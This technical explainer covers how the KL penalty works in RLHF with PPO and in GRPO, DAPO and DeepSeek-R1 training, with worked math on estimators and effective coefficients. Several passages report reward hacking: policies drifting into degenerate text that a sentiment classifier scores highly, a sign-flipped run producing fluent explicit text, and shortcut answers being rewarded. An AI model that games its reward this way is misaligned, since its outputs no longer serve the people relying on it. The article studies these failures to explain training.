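# The KL penalty in GRPO, DAPO and related methods for training language models: what replaces it, and with what effect

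## What was the KL penalty for, and how did it work before GRPO?

The KL penalty lowers a language model's score during training as the model drifts away from a frozen earlier copy of itself. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty became routine in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on human judgments of its outputs. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm for mathematical reasoning that moved the penalty from the reward into the loss. DAPO, a later recipe built on GRPO, removed it. The effect of removing it depends on what the penalty did in its older form and how many of its supposed benefits really came from it.

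### Policies, rewards and advantages

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Sampling means drawing a token at random according to those probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating until the output is complete. The probability of a whole output y, given a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is anything that assigns probabilities to actions in a situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns probabilities to the next token (the action) given the text so far (the situation), so "the policy" here means the language model in training.

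Training also needs a reward, a number that scores an output. This can come from a reward model, a second neural network fitted to human judgments. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations of a text, then fitted a network to predict their choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Their reward model outputs one number per response, and the difference between two responses' numbers gives the log odds that a labeller prefers one to the other.

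A verifiable reward needs no network of this kind, because a rule or a test computes it. In the typical case for mathematics, described by Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) in *A Comedy of Estimators*, a program extracts the final answer from a marked box in the output and returns 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise.

A reward of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard prompt and mediocre on an easy one, so algorithms subtract a baseline, roughly the reward the policy could expect anyway, and call the difference the advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. Older algorithms got the baseline from a value function, another network that predicts the expected reward. GRPO uses the mean reward of a group of outputs to the same prompt.

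### The clipped ratio in PPO

Before GRPO, researchers usually applied the KL penalty with PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* for simulated robots and Atari games. In each round of PPO, a copy of the current policy, called the rollout policy, generates a batch of outputs. The algorithm computes their advantages and then takes several gradient steps on the batch. Reusing the batch requires generating fewer outputs, but those outputs become less representative of the policy as it changes, and Schulman and colleagues warn that naive reuse often produces "destructively large policy updates".

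Their remedy tracks, for each token, the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the rollout policy:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\qquad L=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

Here A is the advantage and ε is a small number, typically 0.2. Suppose the rollout policy gave a token probability 0.10. If the token's advantage is positive, the objective improves as the probability rises to 0.12, then stays flat because of the clipping. With a negative advantage, it stops improving once the probability falls to 0.08. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided, so if a token with a positive advantage has become less probable, the full gradient still acts to raise its probability.

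PPO with clipping (ε = 0.2) averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The same objective with no clipping and no penalty averaged −0.39, because training on one task left the policy far worse than random.

### The penalty inside the reward

The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model, a frozen copy, usually of the model from which training started. The idea predates large language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a small recurrent network to compose melodies, with rewards for obeying rules of music theory. They kept a fixed copy of the original network so that training on the rules would not erase what the network had learned from real melodies. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2.

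For a given prompt, the divergence from policy to reference model is

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The sum runs over every possible output, and there are far too many to enumerate. But it is an average over the policy's own outputs, so a sample from the policy gives an estimate: take the output, compute the log of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and stop there. This log-ratio is the k1 estimator. The classic recipe subtracts it from the reward, with a weight β, the KL coefficient:

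$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Ziegler and colleagues used this formula. So did Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and the InstructGPT paper kept it as part of its objective. The log of a product is a sum of logs, so the penalty splits neatly into one piece per token. The reward model scores only the finished output, and its score arrives at the last token T:

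$$R_t=-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}r(x,y)&\text{if }t=T\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For example, suppose β is 0.05 and the reference model gives a token probability 0.1. If the policy has raised this probability to 0.4 and samples the token, the reward at that step falls by 0.05 × log 4, or about 0.07. If the policy has instead lowered the probability to 0.05 and still samples the token, the reward rises by about 0.035. The penalty on a single token can therefore be positive or negative, but its average over the policy's outputs is never negative.

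With KL in the reward, the penalty enters the advantage along with the rest of the reward, and PPO raises or lowers token probabilities accordingly, without differentiating the penalty itself.

The penalty also depends on the direction of the divergence. The version above, reverse KL, averages over what the policy writes, while forward KL averages over what the reference model writes. Reverse KL heavily penalizes outputs that the reference model would almost never produce, but penalizes omissions only lightly. For example, a policy that discards half of the reference model's probability mass and rescales the rest has a reverse KL of log 2, about 0.69, but an infinite forward KL. At β = 0.05, the reverse KL penalty reduces the reward by only 0.035.

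Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. A fixed β did not control the KL reliably, since runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments they therefore set a target KL and adjusted β after each batch, raising it if the KL was above the target and lowering it if the KL was below, by at most 2 percent at a time. For a task of continuing stories in a positive tone, the target was 10 nats (a nat is the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). At 10 nats, a typical output is about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference model, which is a factor of about 1.5 per token over a 24-token continuation.

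### Three jobs claimed for it

One purpose of the KL penalty was to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. A reward model fitted to one kind of text has to extrapolate when it scores another. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the learned reward is valid. Stiennon and colleagues gave the same reason, and Ouyang and colleagues added a per-token penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Ziegler and colleagues also kept collecting human labels on the policy's latest outputs and refitting the reward model, which they found important for summarisation, though it made quality control much harder. The penalty is therefore partly a substitute for new labels. How well it serves this purpose is disputed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at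 a chosen KL. This reason for the penalty is also much weaker with verifiable rewards, because a rule that checks an answer against the known one has no training distribution to leave, though the policy may still exploit a badly written rule.

In the story task, the reward concerned only style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They printed some samples from a run without the penalty, in which a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The continuations contain strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier presumably scored as very positive. A few samples from one small task are weak evidence, but the loss of fluency in them is obvious.

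An accident in the same project shows the limits of fluency as a safeguard. A coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and the team reports that the resulting model was optimized for negative sentiment while its output stayed close to natural language. Because labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to produce only such text, in good English, whatever the prompt.

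Stiennon and colleagues say that the KL penalty deters the policy from "collapsing to a single mode", that is, from always giving the same sort of output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) generalised this argument in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If the only aim is to maximise expected reward and one output scores highest, the best policy produces that output every time. Better exploration or a perfect reward would not change this, because giving any probability to a lower-scoring output reduces the average reward.

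Shah and colleagues write that the penalty is also meant to keep the model from forgetting abilities it had before. The older papers justify the penalty mainly by the other three purposes.

### The ideal optimum

With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has an exact form. Define a target distribution by taking the reference model's probabilities, multiplying each by the exponential of reward over β, and dividing by a constant Z so that they sum to one:

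$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logs and rearranging gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substitute this for r in the penalised objective and the reference model cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on the policy, so the objective is at its optimum when the last term is zero, which happens only when the policy equals π\*. Ziegler and colleagues already used this result, Korbak and colleagues built their argument on it, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reproduces the proof for agents that act over many steps. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, where the reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and β sets how much the evidence counts.

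Suppose a prompt has one right answer, with reference probability 0.2 and reward 1, and one wrong answer, with reference probability 0.8 and reward 0. At β = 0.5, the right answer has weight 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 and the wrong one has weight 0.8, so the right answer's final probability is 1.48/2.28 ≈ 0.65. At β = 0.1, the right answer's weight rises to 0.2 × e¹⁰ ≈ 4,405 while the wrong one's stays at 0.8, which gives the right answer a final probability of about 0.9998.

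At β = 0.5, an ideal learner that is told which answer is right maximizes the objective by giving that answer with probability 0.65, for a net score of 0.41. Giving it every time would earn a reward of 1 and incur a penalty of 0.5 × log 5 ≈ 0.80, for a net score just under 0.20. Not training at all would score 0.20.

The exponential makes the penalty's effect very sensitive to β, and the result also depends on the probability the reference model gives each answer. A right answer with reference probability 0.001 would reach 0.96 at β = 0.1 but only 0.007 at β = 0.5. An answer with reference probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

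The formula also makes the claim about variety precise. Two outputs with the same reward get the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model. If the right answer above consists of two equally correct solutions with reference probabilities 0.15 and 0.05, they end at about 0.75 and 0.25 when β = 0.1. If training maximised reward alone, any split between them would be equally good, including one that drops the rarer solution entirely.

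All of this describes the optimum over all possible distributions, which a real network does not reach in a finite amount of training. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that optimum in their sentiment task by drawing many samples from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million sampled continuations, the length of their main runs, the trained policy still fell well short of the best reward available at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing β, but they conclude that staying close to a target distribution, rather than maximising reward, seems to account for the method's success. Recipes that train without the penalty test this strong claim.

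### Distance from the reference, distance from the rollout policy, and entropy

The KL penalty is easy to confuse with two other restraints, partly because the same papers use all the same words for them.

Clipping limits movement away from the rollout policy, but the rollout policy is replaced every round. A token that starts at probability 0.01 and rises by 20 percent in each of ten rounds reaches 0.062 without ever exceeding a 20 percent limit. Of the two, only the KL penalty responds to the total change, because it compares the policy with a frozen reference model. Recipes routinely use both. *REBEL* (2024), for instance, lists a clip ratio of 0.2 and a KL coefficient of 0.05 for its PPO summarisation baseline.

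The PPO paper also tests a "KL penalty", with a coefficient β and an adaptive controller, which is easy to confuse with a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference. The PPO penalty measures distance from the rollout policy and is an alternative to clipping as a way to limit step size. It did worse than clipping (0.74 at best, against 0.82), but that result has no bearing on the value of a fixed reference.

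Entropy is different again, because it involves no second model. It measures how spread out the policy's own next-token probabilities are: zero when one token has all the probability, highest when every token is equally likely. An entropy bonus is an explicit term that rewards spread, and the PPO paper includes one as an option, alongside clipping. Both Ziegler and Stiennon say that the KL penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which is true of half of it:

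$$-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\,\text{H}(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}]$$

H is the entropy of the policy's outputs. The other half rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Neither half is enough alone. Jaques and colleagues considered dropping the entropy and keeping only the reference model's log-probability, but the optimal policy is then deterministic and always chooses the same next note. Ziegler and colleagues tried an entropy bonus with no KL penalty. With neither the bonus nor the penalty, the two continuations they print for one prompt are the same string of nonsense. With the entropy bonus, the two differ but are still nonsense. An entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty whose reference model assigns every string of tokens the same probability, so it does not favour a sentence over gibberish with the same reward.

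## How does GRPO put the KL term in its loss, and how strong is it?

GRPO was designed to reduce the memory and computation that PPO needs. PPO's value function is usually a network about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory. It is also hard to train, because it has to predict the reward from every token, but the reward usually arrives only at the last one. Replacing the value function with a group baseline gave Shao and colleagues a reason to move the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. It also changed the penalty's strength in a way that the coefficient alone does not show.

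### From a group of outputs to a loss

For each question, the rollout policy samples a group of G outputs, and a reward model or a rule scores each one. GRPO then standardises the scores. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each and divides by the group's standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\sigma}$$

Every token in output i receives the same advantage. In a group of 8 outputs where 2 are correct (reward 1) and 6 are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and σ is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct output gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

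Shao and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the same KL term but scores each step of the reasoning. It standardises the step scores across the whole group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores from its own step onward. This version did better in their tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

The advantages go into PPO's clipped objective, and GRPO subtracts the KL term at each token:

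$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,k_{i,t}\Big\}\right]$$

$$k_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-1$$

Here ρ is the ratio of the current policy's probability to the rollout policy's, as in PPO, |y| is the number of tokens in the output, and k uses the probabilities of the sampled token. Training maximises J, or equivalently minimises the loss −J, so it differentiates the penalty directly.

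The quantity k is the k3 estimator. It equals the plain log-ratio (k1) plus an extra piece, π_ref/π − 1, which averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy. So k3 has the same average as k1, namely the reverse KL, but it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. Suppose the reference model gives a token probability 0.1. If the policy has raised this to 0.4, k1 is 1.39 and k3 is 0.64. If the policy has lowered it to 0.05, k1 is −0.69 and k3 is 0.31. The old recipe would have added to the reward in the second case, while GRPO subtracts something in both. (An estimator can have the right average and still have the wrong gradient, which turns out to matter for k3.)

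### Why the term left the reward

Shao and colleagues add the KL term to the loss to avoid "complicating the calculation" of the advantage. They don't explain the complication, but one could arise if GRPO subtracted the penalty from each output's reward before standardising. In a group where every answer is wrong, the rewards would then differ only in their penalties. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation of those penalties would inflate the differences into advantages as large as those from real successes. Penalties at individual tokens would also be awkward, since GRPO has no value function to supply a baseline for each position.

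DeepSeek later gave another reason for moving the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how the company used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They note in the supplement that PPO maximises cumulative reward, so a penalty in the reward adds up over the whole output, which may discourage long responses.

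A KL penalty summed over all the tokens in an output could become large. If the policy drifts by 0.01 nats per token, an output of 1,000 tokens accumulates 10 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.5 at β = 0.05. An output of 10,000 tokens accumulates 100 nats and a penalty of 5, five times the reward for a correct answer. In GRPO's loss, each token's term includes only that token's divergence, and the objective averages over the tokens in an output, so length alone does not increase the penalty.

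The argument is plausible for models whose responses grow to thousands of tokens during training, but the supplement's comparison of PPO and GRPO does not test it, because the comparison changes the whole algorithm and not just where the penalty goes. On a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting, then nearly caught up after the team tuned a parameter of PPO's advantage estimator.

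### One update per batch

In the original GRPO run, Shao and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked solutions and trained it on about 144,000 mathematics questions. They set the KL coefficient β to 0.04, sampled 64 outputs per question, and updated the policy once after each round of sampling. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on the GSM8K benchmark (school-level word problems) and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on the MATH benchmark (competition problems).

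With a single update, the current policy is still identical to the rollout policy when the algorithm computes the gradient, so the ratio ρ is 1 for every token and clipping has no effect. The policy still learns, because the ratio's gradient is not zero even where its value is 1. Shao and colleagues use the same simplification in their appendix, removing the minimum and the clipping from the objective before deriving its gradient.

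That leaves the KL term as the only explicit restraint on the policy. The learning rate and the number of steps also limit how far the policy moves, but regardless of where it started. In the appendix's gradient, the weight on each token is A + β(π_ref/π − 1), so for a token that has become more probable than in the reference model, the KL term subtracts at most β, which is 0.04. By comparison, the advantages in the group of 8 above were +1.73 and −0.58.

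Shao and colleagues also describe an iterative variant, which copies the current policy into the reference model at the start of each round. It then trains the policy for a set number of steps and updates the reward model on the policy's recent outputs, mixed with 10 percent of older data. They proposed this variant because an old reward model may no longer be able to supervise a policy that has changed.

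Iterative GRPO resets the reference model to the current policy each round, which returns the KL divergence to zero. The penalty therefore restrains drift within a round but doesn't limit total drift across rounds. Two rounds improved accuracy noticeably, with most of the gain in the first. But the method also updates the reward model each round, so we can't tell from this result which change helped.

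### What a coefficient of 0.04 amounts to

GRPO's β of 0.04 is not directly comparable to the similar coefficients in older recipes, because those weighed the penalty against the raw reward, whereas GRPO divides the reward by σ and leaves the penalty unchanged. Multiplying the whole objective by σ restores the units of the raw reward and makes the penalty coefficient β·σ. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, also interpret β·σ as the effective strength of the regularisation.

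With rewards of 0 and 1, σ is √(s(1 − s)), where s is the share of correct outputs in the group. Since σ can't exceed 0.5, the effective coefficient is at most 0.02 when β = 0.04.

| Correct outputs in the group | σ | Advantage of a correct output | Effective coefficient at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of 64 | 0.500 | +1.00 | 0.020 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.433 | +1.73 | 0.017 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.331 | +2.65 | 0.013 |
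| 1 of 64 | 0.124 | +7.94 | 0.005 |

The KL term is therefore weakest, relative to the reward, on prompts where either success or failure is rare. A group with 63 correct answers out of 64 has the same σ as a group with 1 out of 64, though the policy has little left to gain when it already gets 63 right. These figures apply to a verifiable reward. Shao and colleagues trained with a learned reward model, whose scores can take any value, so σ depended on how widely the scores in each group varied.

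Standardising is also convenient because the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the balance between reward and penalty. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, but in the older method it would cut the penalty's relative weight to a tenth.

When all the outputs in a group receive the same reward, σ and every numerator are zero, and the advantages are set to zero by convention, so only the KL term remains. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates such problems by sampling 512 outputs per problem from a small mathematics model, and notes that KL regularisation then dominates the update. Problems that the policy always or never solves therefore pull it back toward the reference model. This pull is zero while the two models agree and appears as they diverge.

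Groups with no correct answer partly offset the KL term's weakness on hard prompts, because they contribute only the pull toward the reference model. Suppose the policy solves a problem once in 64 attempts on average. About 88 percent of groups of 8 outputs will contain no correct answer, and the effective KL coefficient, averaged over many groups, is about 0.015. With groups of 64, most groups contain at least one correct answer, and the average falls to about 0.006. With larger groups, the policy therefore learns more from a hard problem, but it is also held less tightly to the reference model on that problem.

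The paper on sample difficulty gives some evidence about such problems from experiments that train a model on one problem at a time and track its reward and its KL from the reference model. In the plotted examples, the model reached a high reward on the hard problem (which it had failed in eight attempts before training) only with much larger growth in KL than on the easy and medium ones.

A weak penalty isn't necessarily the cause, because making a rare answer common always requires a large change in the model. Raising the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.9 takes a KL divergence of at least 0.37 nats, while raising it from 0.001 to 0.9 takes at least 5.9. A more worrying finding is that, on the hard problems that damaged the model's general accuracy, the rewarded outputs often reached the right answer by a shortcut or by luck. In one case the model answered a geometry problem with "40"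 and no reasoning. GRPO gives such an output a very large advantage because the rest of its group failed.

### Where training would settle

The effective coefficient describes the balance in a single update. To see where repeated updates lead, Vojnovic and Yun look for a stationary policy, one that GRPO would leave unchanged if it sampled its groups from that policy. They ignore clipping and treat each complete answer as a single choice. Such a policy must satisfy

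$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1-a(y)/\beta}$$

for every output y that it still produces, where a(y) is the average advantage of y in groups drawn from the policy itself. The multiplier on the reference probability is no longer the older recipe's exponential, partly because of the standardised rewards and partly because k3, differentiated as GRPO does it, acts like a forward KL penalty. (Vojnovic and Yun call that direction "reverse".)

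Probabilities can't be negative or infinite, so a(y) must stay below β. At β = 0.04, then, the policy settles only when no output that it still produces beats the group's average by as much as 0.04 standard deviations. That is a demanding condition, and with one right and one wrong answer the policy can meet it only by giving the right answer almost every time. In the limit of large groups, the average advantage of the right answer is √((1 − π)/π), where π is now its probability. Putting this into the equation above and solving gives

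$$\pi=\frac{2\beta^2p+1+\sqrt{1+4\beta^2p(1-p)}}{2(1+\beta^2)}$$

where p is the probability of the right answer under the reference model. The result is never below 1/(1 + β²), however small p is, provided it isn't zero. At β = 0.04 this floor is 0.998. For groups of two, where the better output always gets +1 and the worse one −1, the floor is 1 − β, or 0.96.

The table below compares this with the ideal optimum of the older recipe when the right answer gets a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0.

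| β | Reference probability of the right answer | Final probability, KL in the reward | Final probability, GRPO with large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9998 | 0.994 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.990 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | above 0.9999 | 0.999 |
| 0.04 | 0.001 | above 0.9999 | 0.998 |

With a strong penalty, the older recipe keeps a rare answer rare, while GRPO raises its probability to 0.80 even at β = 0.5. With a weak penalty, GRPO leaves slightly more probability on the wrong answer than the older recipe does. The reference model in GRPO therefore has little influence on which answer becomes most likely, and mainly keeps a little probability on the other one. Vojnovic and Yun note that β = 0.04 was the default in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, and suggest that at such values the outcome "may predominantly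 reflect the reward preference".

The analysis finds the point where training would settle, but doesn't show that training reaches it. A correct answer with probability 0.001 appears in only about 6 percent of groups of 64, and until one appears, GRPO has no correct answer to reinforce. The analysis leaves out this problem because it assumes arbitrarily large groups. A real network also can't set the probability of each answer independently, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt.

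### DeepSeek-R1's settings

A year after GRPO appeared, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a β of 0.001, a fortieth of the earlier value (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It learned by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model, with rule-based rewards for correct answers and for following the required format. Each step used 32 questions with 16 outputs apiece. If 4 of the 16 outputs for a question are correct and all follow the format, the effective coefficient is 0.0004. Under Vojnovic and Yun's formula, the wrong answer would then have a probability of at most one in a million in the two-answer case with large groups.

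DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, so the penalty measured drift only since the last replacement, not the total distance from the base model. The supplement to the *Nature* paper explains the replacements as a compromise between room for exploration and stability, since the policy can move a long way from the initial reference model over thousands of steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over the run, and the policy presumably ended far from the base model.

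DeepSeek-R1 started from a model fine-tuned on a few thousand worked examples in a conversational style. Its first stage of reinforcement learning used the same β and reset schedule.

Clipping could affect these runs, though it could not affect the original one. Each round of sampling produced 8,192 outputs, which DeepSeek split at random into 16 smaller batches and used for 16 updates. After the first update, the policy differs from the rollout policy, so the ratio can differ from 1. But in DeepSeek-R1's first stage the clip ratio ε was 10, compared with a typical value of 0.2. The upper limit on the ratio is then 11, so a token's probability could rise from 0.05 to 0.55 before clipping removed the incentive to raise it further. The lower limit is −9, which a ratio of two probabilities can't reach, so clipping never limited how far a probability could fall. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that a lower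 ε can cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one may make training unstable.

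## Does GRPO's term push the model the way a KL penalty should?

GRPO's KL term restrains the model, but it pushes in a different direction from the penalty it replaced. The k3 estimator is unbiased, so its average equals the KL it is meant to estimate. But training updates the policy using the estimator's gradient, not its value, and the gradient of k3 estimates the gradient of the forward KL.

### Why an unbiased estimate can have a biased gradient

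The reverse KL is an average over tokens that the policy itself samples. A change in the policy's parameters therefore affects it in two ways: it alters how often each token comes up, and it alters the number k that each token contributes. For a single token, the product rule gives

$$\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)\,k(y)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\nabla k(y)\big]$$

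where ∇log π(y), called the score, is the direction that raises the log-probability of token y fastest.

Putting k in the reward produces only the first term, because the algorithm multiplies the reward by the score and treats the reward as a fixed number. Putting k in the loss produces only the second, because the training software differentiates k for the tokens already drawn and doesn't account for how changing the policy changes which tokens are drawn. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in open-source libraries, including TRL, and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) also notes that the gradient of an average is not the average of the gradients when the samples being averaged come from the policy.

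How much the missing half of the gradient matters depends on the estimator. With k1 in the loss, the derivative of log(π/π_ref) equals the derivative of log π, known as the score, because the reference model is constant. The score averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to one. So k1 in the loss adds noise to the gradient without pulling the model toward the reference. The classic recipe, which puts k1 in the reward, still gets the full reverse KL gradient on average, because the term it leaves out is this score.

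With k3 in the loss, which is GRPO's choice, the derivative is (1 − π_ref/π) times the score. The 1 averages to zero again. In the remainder, the division by π turns an average over the policy's tokens into an average over the reference model's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\Big)\nabla\log\pi\Big]=-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi\big]=\nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

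That is the gradient of the forward KL. Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse", which makes their paper confusing to read beside others. Putting k3 in the reward gives the full gradient minus this piece, which is the reverse KL gradient minus the forward KL gradient.

Tang and Munos show that GRPO's restraint on the model is an accident of how the KL is estimated. The k3 estimator includes a piece that averages zero, π_ref/π − 1, whose only purpose is to reduce noise. Multiplying this piece by any number λ leaves the estimate unbiased. But when the term sits in the loss, its gradient is λ times the forward KL gradient, so λ = 2 doubles the restraint and λ = 0 removes it.

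### A two-token example

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The policy has moved to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Both estimators average 0.368, the correct reverse KL. The table shows the average gradient on A's logit (the network's score for A before conversion to probabilities). A positive number means the penalty pushes A's probability down, toward the reference model's 0.5.

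| Term | Policy 0.9/0.1, reference 0.5/0.5 | Policy 0.99/0.01, reference 0.5/0.5 | Policy 0.5/0.5, reference 0.01/0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (reverse KL) | 0.198 | 0.045 | 1.149 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | 0.400 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.202 | −0.445 | 0.659 |

In the first two columns, the policy gives almost no probability to token B, while the reference model gives it substantial probability. The reverse KL's pull back toward the reference is weak and gets weaker as B's probability approaches zero, while GRPO's pull gets stronger. At 0.99, GRPO's pull is more than ten times the reverse KL's.

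In the third column, by contrast, the policy puts half its probability on token A, which the reference model would almost never write. The reverse KL pushes the policy back strongly, and would push harder if the reference probability of A were lower, whereas GRPO's gradient on the logit can never exceed 1 in this two-token setting. So GRPO's term is comparatively weak in the case Ziegler and colleagues wanted a penalty for, when the policy starts to write strings that no sensible model would produce.

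The strong pull in the second column is also unreliable, because nearly all of it comes from token B, which the policy samples once in a hundred times. Each sampled B contributes 48.5 to the gradient, compared with 0.005 for each sampled A. A batch of 64 tokens has about an even chance of containing no B, and the average pull is then a hundredth of the figure in the table. The reverse KL also depends on the rare token, but each B contributes only 3.9, because its weight grows with the logarithm of the ratio instead of the ratio itself.

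*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same two tails. For tokens that have become much more probable than in the reference model, k3's weight levels off at 1, while the correct weight keeps growing. For tokens that have become much less probable, k3's weight grows very rapidly. The paper shows that the variance of k3's weight equals the chi-square divergence between the two models, which rare events tend to dominate.

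This helps explain an apparent contradiction. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, says that GRPO's KL term "barely regularizes despite a reasonable β", yet the average gradient in the first two columns is larger than the correct one. These can both be true because GRPO's pull is weak on tokens to which the policy gives high probability, and those are most of the tokens in most batches. Occasional strong pulls on other tokens make the average large.

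In the last row of the table, where k3 is in the reward, the first two entries are negative, so the "penalty" drives the policy further from the reference model. k3 is never negative, so it penalizes every sampled token, and it penalizes the token that has become rare the most. Training then makes that token even rarer, which raises its penalty again. k1 avoids this because its value for the rare token is negative, and subtracting a negative penalty gives the token a bonus.

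### Whole outputs and old batches

Each token a language model chooses affects everything it writes afterwards. A policy might begin a digression with an ordinary token and then continue with fifty tokens that are very unlikely under the reference model. A loss that adds up a separate KL term for each token doesn't penalize the first token for the divergence that follows it. Tang and Munos show that even with the right estimator, such a loss gives at best part of the gradient of the KL between whole outputs. With k3 it doesn't give even part of that gradient, because the forward KL would require outputs sampled from the reference model, and GRPO samples its outputs from the policy.

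With k1 in the reward, by contrast, each token's gradient includes the penalties on all later tokens. This accumulation is part of the gradient of the KL between whole outputs, though DeepSeek counted it as a defect. It is reasonable to prefer a penalty that ignores length, but that penalty is no longer the KL between whole outputs.

Taking several updates on one batch introduces a further error. After the first update, the tokens no longer come from the current policy, so a plain average over them does not correctly estimate the average under that policy. The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's term by PPO's ratio ρ. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO applies this ratio to the advantage but not to the KL term.

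### What happens in training

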